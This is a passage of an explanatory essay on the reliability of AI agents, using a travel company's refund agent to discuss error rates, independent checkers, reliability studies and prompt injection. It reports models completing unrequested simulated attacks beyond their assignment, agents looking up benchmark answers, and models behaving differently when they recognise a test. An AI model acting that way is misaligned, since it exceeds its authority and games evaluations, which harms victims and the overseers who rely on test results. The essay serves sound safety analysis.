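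Proofs can also contain errors, and they apply to a description of the system, which may differ from the system itself. For example, the code could enforce the rule perfectly and still send money to the wrong person if the booking database contained the wrong card. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that even expensive analyses used to claim that accidents are extremely improbable are "so often wrong".

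Another approach is to design the system so that no single component has to be extremely reliable. In the early 1990s, guidelines for British nuclear power stations did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was called on. If the plant needed more protection than that, engineers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

The travel company could similarly add a second model that checks each refund. If the agent gets one refund in 100 wrong, the checker misses one wrong refund in 100, and the two fail independently, only one refund in 10,000 would go out wrong. The company might hope to show this by testing the agent on 299 ordinary requests and the checker on 299 wrong refunds.

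Butler and Finelli warn against this shortcut. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that inputs that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the others. Two language models might likewise misread the same fare rule, and then the checker would approve the refunds that the agent got wrong. To show an error rate of one in 10,000 without assuming independence, the company would have to test the agent and the checker together on 29,956 requests.

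## Do more capable models remove these obstacles?

Instead of spending months on tests of its present agent, the travel company could wait for a better model. Whether that would help depends on what the company wants from it:

- Failures become rarer on the same task. The agent makes fewer mistakes with the refunds it handles today.
- Failures become rare enough on the tasks people then delegate. Once refunds go well, the company will want the agent to rebook whole trips, and that has to go well too.
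- The worst case has a limit. However rarely the agent fails, no single failure costs more than the company can bear.

A new model could make fewer mistakes with refunds and still fail often at rebooking trips. Or it could do both jobs well for a year and then send one passenger's records to a stranger.

### Fewer failures on the same task

Small improvements in accuracy can make a big difference to long tasks. Sinha and colleagues point out that progress seems to slow down on short tests once models get nearly everything right, but that it can still let them complete much longer tasks. The formula p^n shows how:

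| Accuracy per step | Gain over the row above | Longest task with a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | – | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 0.5 points | 138 steps |
| 99.75% | 0.25 points | 277 steps |
| 99.875% | 0.125 points | 554 steps |

Each gain is half the size of the one before, yet the task length still doubles. The formula assumes a constant error rate and no recovery, but the running-sum experiment supports the conclusion without those assumptions. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even though most of the smaller models were also nearly perfect on the first turn. Combining several answers from one model did not bring the same benefit. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing better on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

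In METR's January 2026 table, the 50% time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which would make it about 17 times as long after a year. Later estimates are slower. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart as it stood before the November update, which would make the horizon eight times as long after a year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calculated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

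The travel company would benefit from this because refunds don't get any longer. In the earlier example, an agent with a 12-hour horizon made between 5 and 26 mistakes a day in 500 ten-minute requests, depending on the curve. After a year of doubling every four months, its horizon would be 96 hours. It would then make fewer than one mistake a day with a constant hazard, or about eight on the Weibull curve. (This keeps the shape of the Weibull curve the same, since Hamilton found no connection between the shape and a model's size.)

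Prompt injection also succeeds less often against newer models, at least in the developers' own tests. But greater capability can't make up for missing information. If the company keeps no record of what its airport staff promise, even a perfect model can't tell whether a customer who claims to have been promised something is telling the truth.

A better model doesn't repair a faulty test either. If the answer key contains the wrong refund, an agent that reads the fare rules correctly fails. Developers can use stronger models to look for such faults, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Pro, but somebody still has to correct them.

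### Two years of models compared

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University examined whether reliability has kept up with capability in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve searching the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

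They ran every task five times and calculated 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures cover | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money | Repeated each task under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests | Made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed names and formats, and wrote five new versions of each request |
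| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (discrimination), and a score that combines the two | Asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Had GPT-4o examine the transcripts |

The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

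Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, while consistency hardly improved. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action in each run but took them in a different order.

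On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all the models. Most models' confidence was also no useful guide to which customers they had served correctly, so the travel company couldn't rely on the agent to pass its doubtful cases to staff. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 identified correctly served customers modestly better than chance.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores of all 15 agents. Grouping them by accuracy and averaging gives the following, where 1 is the best possible score and 0.5 is chance level for discrimination:

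| | Three agents with 17–28% accuracy | Eight agents with 44–71% accuracy | Four agents with 75–80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome in every run | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The agents with middling success rates are the least consistent. The weakest agent, which solved 16.7% of the tasks, scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, because failing a task five times out of five counts as perfectly consistent. An agent that goes from failing most tasks to solving most of them therefore tends to pass through an inconsistent stage, even if it improves steadily. The four strongest agents are past this stage. Their outcomes are more consistent than those of the weakest three, and they solve far more tasks.

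The rise in reliability is also hard to compare with the rise in accuracy because the two scales differ. Overall reliability is 0.69 for the least accurate agent and 0.85 for the most accurate, which closes about half the gap to a perfect score. Accuracy rises from 16.7% to 80%, which closes about three-quarters of the gap to 100%. Reliability still lags behind, but by less than the researchers' description suggests.

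### Corrections to the study

Princeton corrected the measure of consistent outcomes before the final publication. For each task it is now

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An error in the earlier formula had given 0 to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five looked as erratic as one that succeeded three times.

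The researchers also found three weaknesses that could lead agents to GAIA's answers. A folder that the agents could open contained the correct answer to each task. The names of other folders revealed which benchmark it was. Copies of the benchmark were also online, and in many cases agents had gone straight to one. The researchers closed all three routes and fixed several other faults, including one that had made agents fail every task with a spreadsheet.

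Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. They also switched off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. They did not test adversarial attacks, so their results don't show whether newer models resist prompt injection better.

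Rabanser and colleagues expect models to continue failing often on realistic tasks for the foreseeable future, because researchers keep replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones. This is their reply to the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable.

This is a good reason to measure reliability now, but it is less convincing for a company that uses an agent for one fixed job, such as processing refunds. That job doesn't get harder when researchers publish a new benchmark, so an agent might eventually make so few mistakes that it no longer matters whether they follow a pattern.

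### Do larger models make more erratic mistakes?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether the mistakes that remain as models improve are consistent or erratic. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. A refund agent that always misreads the same fare rule has high bias. If it sometimes pays the right amount and sometimes the wrong amount for identical requests, it has high variance. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

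This share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on both science questions and SWE-bench coding tasks. Hard questions take longer, which could be part of the reason, but a model's longer attempts at the same question were also more erratic than its shorter ones, and about equally accurate.

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of error that was erratic fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy.

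The share of mistakes that are erratic can rise even as their number falls. Suppose an old refund agent makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 requests, 50 of them erratic, and a new one makes 20, 16 of them erratic. The erratic share rises from 50% to 80%, but the number of erratic mistakes falls from 50 to 16. The study suggests that models don't become consistent just by getting larger, but it doesn't show that better models are less dependable on the same task.

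The travel company would need different remedies for the two kinds of mistake. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change. They point out that an agent acting in the real world often can't use this method, because it can't undo one attempt before making the next. Taking a vote among several answers before each payment avoids that difficulty.

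Hägele and colleagues also worry about bias from training that rewards the wrong thing. If developers use a flawed grader, a more capable model may learn more precisely what the grader rewards. Faults in the training objective would then account for more of the remaining error as accidental mistakes became rarer. They didn't test this, because they believed their tasks had well-defined goals. They also worked mostly with 2025 models, many of their tests were multiple-choice, and they did not establish why longer attempts are more erratic.

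### Longer tasks as models improve

People tend to give agents longer tasks as the agents improve. On all three curves for METR's data, an agent's success rate depends only on the ratio of the task's length to the agent's horizon. If the horizon becomes eight times as long and a software company moves from one-hour to eight-hour tasks, the agent will fail as often as before, and each failure will waste up to eight hours of work instead of one. Delegated tasks will fail less often only if their length grows more slowly than the horizon.

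Researchers at OpenAI are using agents more. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that their median daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it more than doubled to $23,000. These figures show how quickly people can come to depend on agents that still fail on many tasks, but they don't show whether individual tasks got longer.

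Models may also learn the new tasks more slowly. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and maths, where a program can check the solution. It is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. But checkable work isn't always easier for agents. TechRadar reports that between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

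### Did OpenAI's agents improve on real work?

OpenAI's data on its own research tasks have led to a dispute about how much agents are improving. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam pointed out that agents completed only 86% of tasks without human help even when the work would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. He put their 80% horizon at about 15 minutes for January to July 2026, and found that July alone was similar.

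Naam compared this with the horizon he would expect from METR's chart. Using a rule of thumb that relates METR's horizons to models' scores on a general index of capability, he got an 80% horizon of around four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 16 times as long. He acknowledges that METR's tasks differ from OpenAI's, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

The flat 80% horizon is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later figures, which show unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling from 23% in March to 46% in October. One reason both could be right is that such a short 80% horizon depends almost entirely on performance on short tasks, so agents could get much better at long tasks without lengthening it.

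Vague or impossible requests could also keep the 80% horizon short. If 10% of requests at every length were impossible, the agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a constant hazard, the measured horizon would then be about half as long as the agent's horizon on possible tasks.

The choice of tasks may have changed as well. Suppose researchers noticed that a new model was better and began giving it harder 15-minute jobs. The 80% horizon on the jobs they delegated could then stay flat, even though the agent would have made fewer mistakes on January's jobs. The horizon could also rise without any improvement in the agent if researchers learned which jobs suit it and stopped giving it the rest.

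In November, Naam returned to the question with a longer data series, for which OpenAI had revised its method. His later analysis supports slow progress rather than none. The 80% horizon grew between June and October, but far more slowly than the forecasts he criticises had predicted.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's argument with a METR report on Anthropic. Based partly on non-public data, METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. This is consistent with a short 80% time horizon, because an agent that can't finish the work alone can still speed up researchers who correct its work.

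### Capability can raise the stakes

People give better agents more authority, so each failure can do more damage. The travel company's agent handled 500 refunds a day with a limit of $50 each and got 1% wrong, so the company lost at most about $250 a day. Suppose a new model gets only 0.1% wrong, and the company raises the limit to $2,000. The agent now makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the average daily loss could be as high as $1,000.

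A more capable agent can also do more harm when it oversteps its task. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and the filters might have stopped some of them in ordinary use.

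OpenAI's own test of whether agents exceed their authority had produced the opposite ranking, with no violations by Astra. The two tests used different scenarios. AISI also counted completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate may come partly from greater skill rather than a greater tendency to overstep, though a completed attack harms the victim either way. A company that had seen only OpenAI's result would have badly underestimated what Astra could do in AISI's scenario.

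The company also can't assume that the next version will be safer. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In this case, testing allowed OpenAI to find the problem before the public could use the model.

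Better models alone would not limit the worst case for any of the three obstacles. An agent that gets one refund in a million wrong can still get the largest one wrong. An attacker can keep looking for a message that works, however low the average success rate. And if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good results don't show what it would do at its worst. A company can limit the damage with software that the model can't override, such as a cap on each refund, but that protection would work just as well with a weaker model.

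### How the obstacles make each other worse

Longer tasks expose an agent to more text from strangers. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains a planted command, and the command works 2% of the time. If the agent reads 20 pages per task, an attacker takes over about one task in 25,000. If it reads 2,000 pages, the attacker takes over about one in 250. The model would have to become 100 times as resistant to keep the risk per task the same.

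Remedies for ordinary mistakes may not help with attacks. In MAKER, the million-step puzzle solver, voting among samples worked because most mistakes didn't recur in every sample. If a customer's email contains a planted command, that command is in the input for every sample, so most samples may follow it and outvote the rest. Letting the agent run longer without interruption also gives employees fewer chances to notice that it has begun to follow an attacker's instructions.

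Weak tests can hide both problems. Short tests, whether or not they include attackers, don't show how an agent will behave when it encounters a planted command after three hours of work, with several of its own mistakes in its history. A company that relied on such tests might conclude, without enough evidence, that an agent is nearly safe because it handles 99% of ordinary refunds correctly and resists 98% of planted commands. To check, testers would have to combine long tasks, untrusted content and repeated runs, which is difficult because long tasks are already scarce.

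The Princeton researchers ran into one of these interactions when they tried to measure how reliably agents solve GAIA's tasks, because some agents could look up the answers. An agent that looked up the answer in every run would have seemed accurate and consistent without having the ability that the benchmark was meant to test. Stronger agents are likely to be better at finding such shortcuts and at recognising tests, so testing has to improve along with the models. In METR's November report, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

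### People make mistakes too

Many banks, hospitals and airlines are dependable even though their employees make mistakes and fall for scams, because they limit and check what each person does. One employee enters a large payment and another approves it, clerks can pay out only up to a certain amount, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. Many safeguards for agents, such as approval before a payment and limited access to data, work the same way.

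On this view, the travel company should compare the agent with its staff rather than demand perfection. If clerks get 2% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong, with mistakes that are no more serious, customers are better off with the agent. The company should also check how often clerks believe forged medical letters before it rejects an agent for believing them.

However, copies of one model are more likely than people to fail together. Suppose a fraudulent payment request has a 2% chance of fooling each of 50 clerks, who judge it independently. On average one clerk pays, and it is very unlikely that more than five do. If 50 copies of one model do the same job, and the request has a 2% chance of fooling all of them and otherwise fools none, the average loss is the same, but there is a 2% chance that all 50 pay.

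Attackers can also practise on a rented copy of the model without anyone at the company noticing, whereas a swindler who tries 300 stories on the same clerk will make the clerk suspicious. And an agent can pay many refunds in the time an employee would take to pay one.

Companies make people dependable in ways that don't carry over easily to agents. A clerk who knowingly approves false refunds may lose the job or face prosecution, but the company can't hold an agent responsible in that way. Managers learn over the years what kinds of mistakes their staff make, whereas a supplier may replace an agent's model after a few months. A clerk who has been fooled once will probably remember it, but the experience won't change an agent's behavior unless the company adds the case to its instructions or the developer trains the model on it.

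Intelligence alone doesn't seem to make people or organisations dependable. Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which one group ranked people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by how coherently they behave. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These are only impressions, but they fit the fact that organisations rely on procedures even when they employ very able people.

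The travel company can give its agents such procedures, but it has to make the checks independent. An employee or a model from a different developer could approve large refunds, so that a false message would have to fool both the agent and the approver. The two might still make some of the same mistakes, so the company would have to test them together.
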